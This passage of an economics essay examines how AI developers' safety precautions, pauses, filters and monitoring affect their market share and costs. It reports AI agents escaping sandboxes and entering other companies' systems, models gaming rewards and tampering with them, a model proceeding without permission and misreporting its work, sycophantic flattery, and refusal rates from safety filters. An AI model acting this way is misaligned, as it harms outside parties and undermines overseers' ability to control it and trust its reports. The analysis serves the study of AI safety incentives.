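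A reputation for being trustworthy also doesn't guarantee a large share. Among people in Zou's survey who ranked both, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT for trust, but ChatGPT was the main assistant of 58% of users and Claude of 7%. Habit, price, brand and capability together evidently outweigh the difference in trust. Claude had 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%, so customers can strongly favour a smaller developer for one kind of work. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of people who use it and 41% of people who only knew of it. Using it may create trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to choose it.

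Usage data show real choices but not the reasons for them. *State of AI* describes companies paying high prices for models that do critical work, while hobbyists and automated software move to cheap ones. It attributes the high prices to better quality or an advantage in trust, but the data can't separate the two. The data come from OpenRouter, which also sells access to these models. Fradkin notes that they leave out people who use ChatGPT and similar apps directly, and that a disproportionate amount of OpenRouter's traffic comes from programming and role-play.

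Contract data have the same weakness. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports that 44% of large companies surveyed were using Anthropic's models in production, while OpenAI received about 56% of spending. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and its figures don't measure how many buyers chose a model because it was safer. The best evidence would come from a developer that changed one precaution, kept its model and price the same, and then published what happened to its sales.

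### Whether reliability counts as safety

Critics can object that the precautions customers reward are ordinary product quality. A carmaker that fixes a rattling door has improved its car, but nobody calls the repair a safety programme. On this view, an AI company that counts work to reduce invented facts as safety spending is claiming credit for something it would have done anyway.

Calling a precaution "safety" doesn't change what it costs the developer, because customers pay for what they value. The label matters a great deal to everyone else, and a useful test is whether the precaution also reduces harm to people other than the customer. Fixing a car's brakes passes because brakes also protect pedestrians.

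A lower failure rate doesn't guarantee less total harm, because a better product attracts more use. If a developer cuts the external harm from each use by 10% and usage rises by 4%, total harm from its system falls by 6.4%. If usage rises by more than about 11%, total harm increases. The overall effect also depends on where the extra use comes from. Someone who switches from a more dangerous rival reduces the harm from that rival's system, while someone who would not otherwise have used AI adds harm that didn't exist before.

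Tsoy works through the same problem for harm to consumers that firms don't pay for. Each unit of output does harm of $a_c + b_c/n^{\beta}$, where $a_c$ is the part that training can't remove and $b_c$ scales the part that it can. Better training reduces the second part but makes the product cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of it and cause more of the first. Counting this harm justifies more safety data only if

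$$\frac{b_c}{b} > \frac{a_c}{1-a-w}$$

where $w$ is the cost of running the model for each unit of output, and 1 is the most that any customer would pay for a unit. If training removes half as much harm to consumers as it saves the firm, and $1-a-w$ is 0.4, the unremovable harm must be below 0.2 per unit. The same calculation would work for harm to outsiders that grows with output.

The five precautions give mixed results on this test:

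| Precaution | Outsiders it can protect | When it doesn't protect them |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer invented facts | People about whom a model would invent accusations | The user wants accurate help with a fraud |
| Steadier instruction-following | People affected when a system ignores a safeguard in its instructions | The instructions themselves are harmful |
| Resistance to manipulated inputs | People whose messages or money a hijacked system could reach | The customer is the attacker |
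| Data protection | People whom users describe in conversations | Privacy rules stop staff from noticing misuse |
| Agents that keep to their permissions | Owners of systems that an agent would otherwise enter | The customer grants permissions that let it harm others |

Resistance to manipulated inputs best serves both customers and outsiders, because they usually want protection from the same attacker. Data protection can put their interests in conflict. The guarantee that Zou's respondents valued most was that no human would read their conversations, but it could also remove one way to discover that someone is using a system to plan a crime.

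Developers will spend only as much on a precaution as customers' own losses justify, even if it passes the test. Suppose an agent's mistake costs its owner 50 dollars and a stranger 5,000. One more percentage point of reliability prevents 50.50 dollars of damage per task on average, and the owner would pay 50 cents for it.

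## Precautions that delay or limit capability

A precaution that delays or limits capability can lower a developer's score by making the next product arrive later, restricting what customers do with a product already on sale, or making the model itself worse at its work. Events in 2026 make it possible to roughly estimate the size of each effect, although most of the figures come from the developers themselves.

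### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a sealed computer system, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused parts of their work, and further pauses followed in the autumn. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts practice tasks, called environments, and learns from the scores it receives.

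| Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July incident |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still closed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
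| OpenAI | Release of GPT‑6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's "two-week pause" in the summer was only partial. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could restart. Smaller training runs continued while the largest was on hold.

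OpenAI also slowed work on its next flagship model, GPT‑6 Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The company feared that Astra could find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns. OpenAI announced the slowdown on 7 August and released Astra on 3 September.

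The September pause was broader. On 20 September a model in training, which should have had no internet connection, reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It restarted them on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

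Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that since that pause, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without internet access and intends to continue until it trusts its safeguards. Unlike a pause, this restriction has no end date, and a model that can't practise on the live web may be worse at tasks that need it.

Anthropic had slowed some of its work before the July incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that runs them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security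 efforts* (2026). These last two changes slowed work on customer products but did not stop any model's training.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the six-week delay and said that no incident had prompted it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

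### How a pause becomes a delay

A pause in training can delay a product's release by less than the length of the pause. Suppose a model needs six weeks of reinforcement learning and eight weeks of security testing, and the two can run at the same time. A two-week pause in the learning doesn't delay the release, because the testing takes eight weeks anyway. A three-week pause delays it by one week. If the learning had to finish before the testing began, any pause would delay the release by its full length.

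The actual length of Astra's delay is uncertain. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its announcement, but Axios noted that the planned release date was unclear before the slowdown. OpenAI may have spent some of that time on testing it would have done anyway.

Models released just after a pause may also not show its effects. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 around the time it disclosed its summer pause. In *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, the writer is "pretty sure" that Fable 5.1 had finished training well before the pause, and thinks the pause in training environments was plausibly much more expensive than the pause in evaluations. If so, the delay will appear in a later model, when many other things will also have changed.

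A developer can also recover some of the time lost to a pause by using it for repairs. During Anthropic's April freeze, the staff responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from tasks that rewarded cheating to tasks that didn't work. The repairs presumably saved some time later, since a model learns little from a broken task.

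### The price of a delay

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into a single index of AI capability. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and a later estimate with data to September 2026 put the rise at 14. At these rates, two weeks of progress adds about 0.55 points and six weeks about 1.7.

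We can estimate the cost in dollars by returning to the example of three equal developers with a sharpness of 1, now treating the market's 100 billion dollars as a yearly figure. The cost depends on whether the delayed developer catches up.

If it does, it loses only the sales it would have made during the delay. Suppose the new model would raise its score by 10%, which is worth about 2.2 percentage points of the market. The market takes in about 3.8 billion dollars in two weeks, so a two-week delay would cost the developer about 85 million dollars.

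If a developer that delays a model by two weeks doesn't catch up, every later model also arrives two weeks late, and the developer stays 0.55 points behind where it would have been on Epoch's index. Caoui found that one point on a different benchmark index changed the log odds of winning a user's vote by about 0.034. If a point on Epoch's index had the same effect, the developer would lose 0.4 percentage points of the market, or about 420 million dollars a year, for as long as the lag lasted. The two indices have different scales, so this is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

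The last column of the table gives a third price, for a race to a decisive invention. It uses Gan's illustrative figure for how much an earlier arrival improves a laboratory's odds, and assumes a prize of 100 billion dollars.

| Delay | Progress on Epoch's index | Cost of one late release | Yearly cost of a lasting lag | Cost in a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.44 points | $67 million | $330 million | $600 million |
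| Two weeks | 0.55 points | $85 million | $420 million | $760 million |
| Six weeks | 1.7 points | $260 million | $1.3 billion | $2.3 billion |

The same two-week delay costs a developer five times as much if it never catches up as it does if only one release is late. Amodei probably has a lasting lag in mind when he calls six weeks "substantial". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his argument that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one.

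Epoch's finding that the lead has lasted a median of about seven weeks supports the same conclusion. If a developer's model would have led for seven weeks and its rival keeps to schedule, a two-week delay cuts that lead to five weeks and a six-week delay cuts it to one. Half of all leads are shorter than the median, so some models released two weeks late will never lead. The smooth formula for the cost of a slowing precaution leaves this out because it gives no special value to being first. Where customers choose the top model by default, or newspapers write only about the leader, the last few days of a delay can cost far more than the first few.

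The calculation also assumes that rivals keep working. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training at about the same time, without agreeing to. If two of our three developers fall behind by the same amount, each loses half as much market share as it would if it fell behind alone, because both lose customers only to the third.

Whether a lag lasts depends partly on how much AI contributes to building the next AI. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, the research organisation METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the acceleration to AI. When AI speeds up research in this way, a late model delays the research that would have used it, so the lag can grow.

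Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model in research on future models. Research continues during the wait with the older model. If the new model would speed up research by 20%, the company loses about 2.8 days of work at the old pace with each new model. If the new model would double the speed, the company loses the full 14 days, so the delay sets research back most when AI contributes most to it.

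OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount. Amodei claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to follow its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. A precaution that a company had to take anyway isn't a sacrifice, and outsiders rarely know which precautions were unavoidable. They also can't easily confirm how much safety was gained. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI reported that it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood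 had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Limits on what customers can do

Safety filters are programs, usually smaller AI models, that scan a user's request or the main model's answer and block what they classify as dangerous. They use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a filter Anthropic had built mainly against help with weapons raised the share of ordinary user requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a successor that refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needs one fortieth of the computing of a baseline design, in which one filter examines each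 request and answer together. In the successor, a first filter that needs little computing reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second filter that needs more.

The fall in refusals reduces the score effect, $d$. If a refused request were worth nothing to the customer, and the score were proportional to the fraction of requests the model answered, a refusal rate of 0.38% would cost a developer in our example about 84 million dollars a year. At 0.05% the cost would be about 11 million. Real customers may react more strongly, since a refusal may make them wonder what else the product will refuse.

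An average refusal rate also doesn't show who receives the refusals. If 1% of customers received all of them, an overall rate of 0.05% would be 5% for those customers. Biologists and security engineers are the most likely to be refused, because their ordinary work resembles what the filters are meant to block. Developers can reduce the problem by varying the filter's strictness. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests when an account appears risky, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which lets the model be more lenient with everyone else.

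A developer that can buy more chips would pay an extra $237 million if its billion-dollar bill for serving customers rose by 23.7%. If it cannot get more chips, part of the effect is a lower score instead of a higher bill.

Filters for chatbots became cheaper, but monitoring agents added a new expense. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began checking every step its most capable models take when using tools, during training as well as testing. Detectors run on every fragment of text the model produces and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it checks, with wide variation between tasks.

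How much that slows the company depends on how much of its computing it monitors. If we assume that the monitored work makes up a quarter of its research computing, monitoring adds 5% to the total, so a fixed pool of chips does about 4.8% less research. If performance grows with the square root of computing power, as in the illustration by Jensen and colleagues, it falls by 2.4%. A developer in our example would then lose about 530 million dollars of market value a year, more than it loses from a lasting two-week lag. A permanent overhead can therefore cost more than a pause, even though it attracts less attention. OpenAI, however, has reasons to bring the overhead down quickly.

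Customers met similar controls when Astra went on sale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the model's safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but the task stops for businesses that reach the model through their own software. OpenAI expected the safeguards to disrupt users more at launch than it ultimately intended.

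OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to obtain prohibited help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. A model that refused every request would score 100% on such a test but be useless to customers. Customers need to know how often the checks interrupt legitimate work, but *Path to Astra* doesn't give that rate, and without it nobody outside OpenAI can estimate $d$.

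OpenAI also withheld Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities from most customers. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later through a programme for people who defend systems. A developer that withholds a feature can lose at most the income from customers who wanted it. If security work made up 5% of our 100-billion-dollar market and a developer withheld enough to halve its score among those customers, its share of that work would fall from 33% to 20%, a loss of about 670 million dollars a year. If they all left, it would lose at most 1.7 billion. Widening access to vetted customers recovers part of this income while still keeping the feature from most people who would misuse it.

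### Ability lost in safety training

A developer can also train the model itself to decline dangerous requests, but this training can damage other skills. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training a model to reason well had made it more willing to help with harmful requests. The researchers then gave these models additional safety training, using one of two sets of examples, and tested their safety and their accuracy on mathematics and science problems.

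Training examples that showed careful reasoning before a safe answer lowered the model's accuracy by about 7%, but the model still answered many harmful requests. Examples with a very short thought followed by a flat refusal removed almost all of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by about 31%. A plausible reason for the larger drop is that the second set taught the model to think less as well as to refuse.

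Later work suggests that much of this loss came from the method. Wang, Tu and colleagues (*STAR-1*, 2025) trained reasoning models on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. On average, safety improved by 40% and reasoning ability fell by 1.1%. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, 2025) restricted safety training to a small set of adjustments to the model, which leaves most of what it has learned in place. They found that the models became safe without losing their reasoning ability.

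If test accuracy alone determined the score, a 31% loss would cut a developer's share in our example from 33% to about 26%, costing about $7.7 billion a year, while a 1.1% loss would cost about $240 million. Neither figure describes a commercial product, because the researchers used openly available models and added safety at the end. Large developers include safety at several stages and can correct a loss of ability before release. The experiments show that the tax depends heavily on technique, which is a reason to distrust any single estimate of it, including one near zero.

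Evidence from the largest models comes mostly from their makers. OpenAI says Astra is much more capable than its predecessor and is its most aligned model so far, meaning the one that most reliably behaves as its developers intend. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT‑5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, yet Astra still solved some of the tasks honestly. The two models differ in far more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show whether that training reduced Astra's capability, or by how much. Mint reports, however, that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation.

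GPT‑6.1 Astra is a more direct example of the trade-off. The new version was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, but in tests it sometimes continued without asking permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." The persistence that helps a model finish difficult work also helps it find a way around a rule that blocks the work.

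### When a slowing precaution pays

OpenAI lost the benefit of a more persistent model when it shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra, but it also avoided selling one that misreported its own work, which customers would probably have noticed. Suppose the extra persistence would have raised the score by 5% and the overstepping and false reports would have lowered it by 4%. Holding the model back then lowers the score by 1%, which costs 222 million dollars a year in our example. A calculation from capability alone would give five times as much. If the faults would have lowered the score by more than the persistence raised it, holding the model back would have been a quality-raising precaution.

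Anthropic may have gained more than it lost by discarding three days of training. The model had learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. In Caoui's data, the log odds of a user voting for an answer were about 0.22 lower when the answer was tentative. A lasting lag of three days is worth about 0.12 points on Epoch's index, or 0.004 in the log odds on the rough conversion used above. Discarding the training would therefore have gained more votes than the delay lost if the fault would otherwise have made more than about one answer in 54 tentative.

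Anthropic's later experiment suggests that larger faults can start in the same way. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards, while the company's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. Few businesses would want to give such a model access to their accounts. The month Anthropic spent repairing environments in April slowed it down but produced something buyers want.

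A delay can also be worth its cost if it prevents a public failure. In our example, a failure that lowers a developer's score by 10% for a year costs the developer 2.2 billion dollars. A two-week delay that the developer later makes up costs 85 million dollars, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of such a failure by about four percentage points. If the two-week lag persists, the delay must reduce the chance by about 19 points for each year of lag. For a persistent six-week lag, the figure is about 57 points per year. These thresholds assume the 10% drop, and they would be higher if customers punished a failure much less than that, as they may.

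A precaution can change from a net loss to a net gain over time, or the reverse. Suppose a two-week pause costs 85 million dollars at once and makes the product 0.5% more attractive afterwards, which is worth about 2.1 million a week. The developer recovers the cost after about 40 weeks if the advantage lasts that long. OpenAI began replacing GPT‑5.5 Instant after three months. An improvement that disappeared with the old model would earn back only 28 million, while one that carried over into later models could eventually repay the whole cost. Cheaper filters and better training methods change the result more slowly by bringing $d$ towards zero, but the score effect turns positive only when customers also value the protection.

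Investors, at least, welcomed a delay on 30 November. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at 106.45 dollars on the day Amodei announced it, a rise Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. With the company worth around 1.3 trillion dollars, the rise added something like 200 billion dollars to its market value, many times any cost in the table above.

A six-week delay can't plausibly explain so large a gain. The same essay proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals too, which could be worth more to shareholders than six weeks of training. The shares had traded only since 19 November, and the company's value had since fallen from a first-day peak of 2 trillion dollars, so large movements were normal. To isolate the effect of the delay, an analyst would at least have to subtract that day's movement in other AI companies' shares, and the remainder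 would still measure what investors expected customers to do.

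## The gap between the safety customers see and the safety they get

Customers can reward a precaution only if they can tell that a developer has taken it. Suppose a precaution would raise the score by $g$ if customers saw its whole benefit, and lowers it by $d$ through delays, refusals or slower answers, which customers always see. If they notice only a fraction $v$ of the benefit, the score effect is

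$$v\,g - d$$

The precaution raises the score when $v$ is above $d/g$ and lowers it when $v$ is below. If $g$ is 0.5% and $d$ is 0.2%, the threshold is 40%. The precaution prevents the same amount of harm whether or not customers notice it, but its effect on market value depends on what they notice. For one of three equal developers in a 100-billion-dollar market at $r = 1$, it gains the developer 67 million dollars of market value if customers notice everything and loses it 44 million if they notice nothing.

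### What customers can check

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson separated search qualities, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only afterward. A buyer can see the style of a dress in the shop but learns how well it wears by wearing it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which a buyer can't judge even in normal use. For example, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how customers who have paid for a repair may still worry that the expert charged for work that was unnecessary or never done.

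Customers can judge few AI precautions before buying (search qualities), although a free trial lets them check qualities that show only in use (experience qualities). Many precautions are credence qualities, which private users, at least, cannot verify even after using the product.

| Precaution | What a customer can learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors in work the customer can test, such as computer code | Whether the code runs | Within minutes |
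| Fewer errors in answers the customer can't test, such as a diagnosis | How convincing the answer sounds | The truth may never emerge |
| Protection of stored conversations | What the privacy policy promises | A leak shows the truth, if it becomes public |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Whether an attack succeeded | After a loss, if the customer can trace it |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | Which harmless requests the system refuses | The benefit never becomes visible |

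Some customers can judge the same precaution better than others. A doctor may spot a wrong diagnosis that a patient would accept, so the people who most need an accurate answer are often the least able to recognise one. A bank can hire specialists to attack an AI agent before buying it, so for the bank, resistance to hidden instructions is close to a search quality, meaning one that buyers can check before purchase.

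When a safeguard against biological misuse prevents an attack, customers can't tell that anyone had planned one, so $v$ is zero. They do see the refusals, so the score effect is $-d$, however much harm the safeguard prevents.

### Two precautions that cost the same

We can put a price on this gap in a market-share contest. Suppose customers treat a dollar of losses that they believe they have avoided like a dollar off the price, and a 1% price cut raises the score by 1%. If a precaution saves a developer's customers $L$ dollars and they notice a fraction $v$ of that, the score rises by $vL$ divided by what they pay, $pV$. The market value won is then

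$$r(1-p)\,v\,L$$

With three equal developers and $r = 1$, each dollar of savings that customers notice wins a developer 67 cents. The table compares two hypothetical precautions that each cost 100 million dollars. One reduces made-up facts in everyday answers, and the other protects AI agents against hidden instructions.

| Precaution | Customers' losses prevented | Fraction noticed | Market value won | Net cost |
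|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer invented facts | $100 million | 100% | $67 million | $33 million |
| Protection against hidden instructions | $400 million | 10% | $27 million | $73 million |
| The same protection, fully visible | $400 million | 100% | $267 million | −$167 million |

A developer that can afford only one of them would do better financially to choose the work on invented facts, even though it prevents a quarter as much harm as the mostly invisible protection. Sharper competition strengthens this preference. At $r = 3$, each dollar of spending that customers notice brings in two dollars, so the work on invented facts earns a profit of 100 million dollars, while the protection still loses 20 million.

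Proof that the protection works would be worth up to 240 million dollars to the developer at $r = 1$, so the developer has a reason to pay for evidence that customers will believe, such as an outside audit. But proof has this value only because customers bear the losses in the example.

### Effort follows what the market can measure

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem inside organisations in 1991. In their model, an employer can measure a worker's results in some tasks but not in others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect what the test leaves out. A fixed salary can therefore serve the employer better than a bonus.

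Customers in effect reward AI developers for the safety work they can see. Suppose a developer has a safety team of 100 people and can't hire more. A 1% increase in visible work adds 22 million dollars of market value, as quality-raising spending did in the earlier example at $r = 1$. A 1% increase in unseen work is worth 11 million dollars to the managers, who want to avoid an accident. If both figures stay constant as people move between tasks, the managers do best to split the team two to one, with 67 people on visible work and 33 on unseen work. At $r = 3$, the value of visible work triples and the value of unseen work doesn't change. The best split is then six to one, which leaves only 14 people on unseen work even though the managers are as worried about accidents as before.

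An employer can solve this problem by weakening the bonus, but customers can't agree among themselves to care less about what they can see. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested putting easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. A developer can do this by giving unseen precautions to a team whose pay and promotions don't depend on sales. This protects the team's priorities but not its budget, because the company still competes for customers.

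The two kinds of work don't always compete for effort. A detailed record of an agent's actions helps customers find the cause of a mistake, and it also helps the developer's staff detect misuse. When visible work makes unseen work easier, rewarding one increases both.

### When users preferred the less safe model

Customers may notice and like a behaviour that harms them. In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT‑4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

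OpenAI's tests of the update on fixed sets of questions had generally given good results. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers on the staff thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

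The fault seems to have come from training the model more directly on what users liked. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several signals, including correctness and safety, into the model's reward. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them, so that answers look preferable without being better. Such training can raise perceived quality while real quality falls.

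OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to soften the effect, and began restoring the old version on Monday. Going by the A/B test alone, holding the update back would have been a precaution that slows capability, because users seemed to prefer the new version. Within days of the full release, it was clear that holding it back would have been better for the product too.

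The episode is weak evidence of how much users prefer flattery, because OpenAI gave no figures for the preference and the A/B test was small. But it shows how an unsafe change can pass a test of customers' preferences. Users and OpenAI found this fault quickly because flattery is easy to recognise. A model that slowly encourages someone's anger or dependence may be harder to catch, because it does so in private and a user who feels supported may give it a thumbs-up.

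OpenAI said afterwards that it would block launches over behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests looked good, and would add tests for sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback. This should help when people come to regret advice they once liked, but it can't help when they never connect the advice with what happened to them.

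The votes that Caoui analysed show a milder form of the same conflict, because users were less likely to vote for a tentative answer. Some tentative answers are evasive, but others are honest about what the model doesn't know. A developer that trains on such votes will discourage both kinds unless it distinguishes between them.

### Safety tests that reward capability

Customers who can't judge safety themselves may rely on published test results, which are useful only if the tests measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety tests measured something different from general capability.

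They first collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's results into one capability score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the single combination of results along which the models differ most. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, scored so that a higher number meant a safer model, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

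| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to get round a model's refusals | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
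| WMDP, biosecurity section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests agreed with each other at an average of 67.5%, so TruthfulQA behaved much like another capability test. A developer could probably raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such a gain as progress in safety. They concluded that around half of the safety tests they studied were closely tied to capability.

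Customers lose nothing if a model is more accurate because it is larger, but a safety budget that includes the cost of enlarging it is misleading. Suppose a developer spends 20 million dollars on precautions that raise quality and 80 million on precautions that slow capability, so its safety mix, the share spent on raising quality, is 20%. If it relabels 100 million dollars of capability work as safety because the work improved the model's score on a truthfulness test, the mix appears to rise to 60%, though the developer has prevented no additional harm.

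The problems at the bottom of the table get worse as models become more capable. The more capable models in the study were more sycophantic and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A developer has to do extra safety work with every new generation just to keep these problems from getting worse, and customers see little of that work.

The choice of formula can decide whether a test rewards capability. The study measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's stated probability and what turned out to be true, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Root mean squared calibration error, which compares stated confidence only with the actual success rate at that level of confidence, had a correlation of 20.1%. A model that always claims to be 90% sure and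 is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that claims 60% and is right 60% of the time. But the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better, only because the first is more accurate.

The study is a limited guide to current products. Its models date from 2024 or earlier. A test whose scores correlate with capability across different models can still be useful for comparing two safety methods on the same model. The biosecurity test measures what a model knows, so a filter that stopped the model from sharing that knowledge wouldn't improve its score. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a test is good.

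Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a safety test should report its correlation with capability, and that developers should claim progress only when safety improves by more than capability alone would explain. The 52.5% fall in hallucinated claims that OpenAI reported for GPT‑5.5 Instant doesn't meet this standard by itself, because a more capable successor would probably have made fewer false claims anyway. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised in 2025 are a better sign, since sycophancy got worse as capability increased in Ren and colleagues' data.

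Tests of how a model behaves can still mislead buyers when the developer chooses which results to publish. A customer who knew that GPT‑6 Astra never tried to cheat in OpenAI's own test, but didn't know what the UK's AI Security Institute found in its simulation, would probably have overestimated how safe the model was.

### Incidents, public stands and sales

OpenAI's reported revenue rose after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one of the most public failures so far. Such failures might be expected to reduce a developer's sales, because customers learn from them about precautions they can't otherwise observe. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed 40 billion dollars, and Axios reported on 29 September that its annual recurring revenue was near 70 billion.

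These figures are poor evidence that customers didn't care. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the two reports may not have measured revenue in the same way. OpenAI also released GPT‑6 Astra on 3 September, between the two reports. If the break-in had lowered OpenAI's score by 10%, our three-developer example at $r = 1$ implies a revenue loss of about 7%. Growth of up to 75% in under seven weeks would hide a loss of that size. If the reports are roughly right, they rule out only a mass departure of customers.

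The break-in also harmed Hugging Face rather than paying ChatGPT customers. Customers who care mainly about their own losses had little reason to leave, unless they took the incident as a sign that OpenAI's agents might misuse their accounts. A much better test would be a case in which a developer's agents emptied its own customers' bank accounts.

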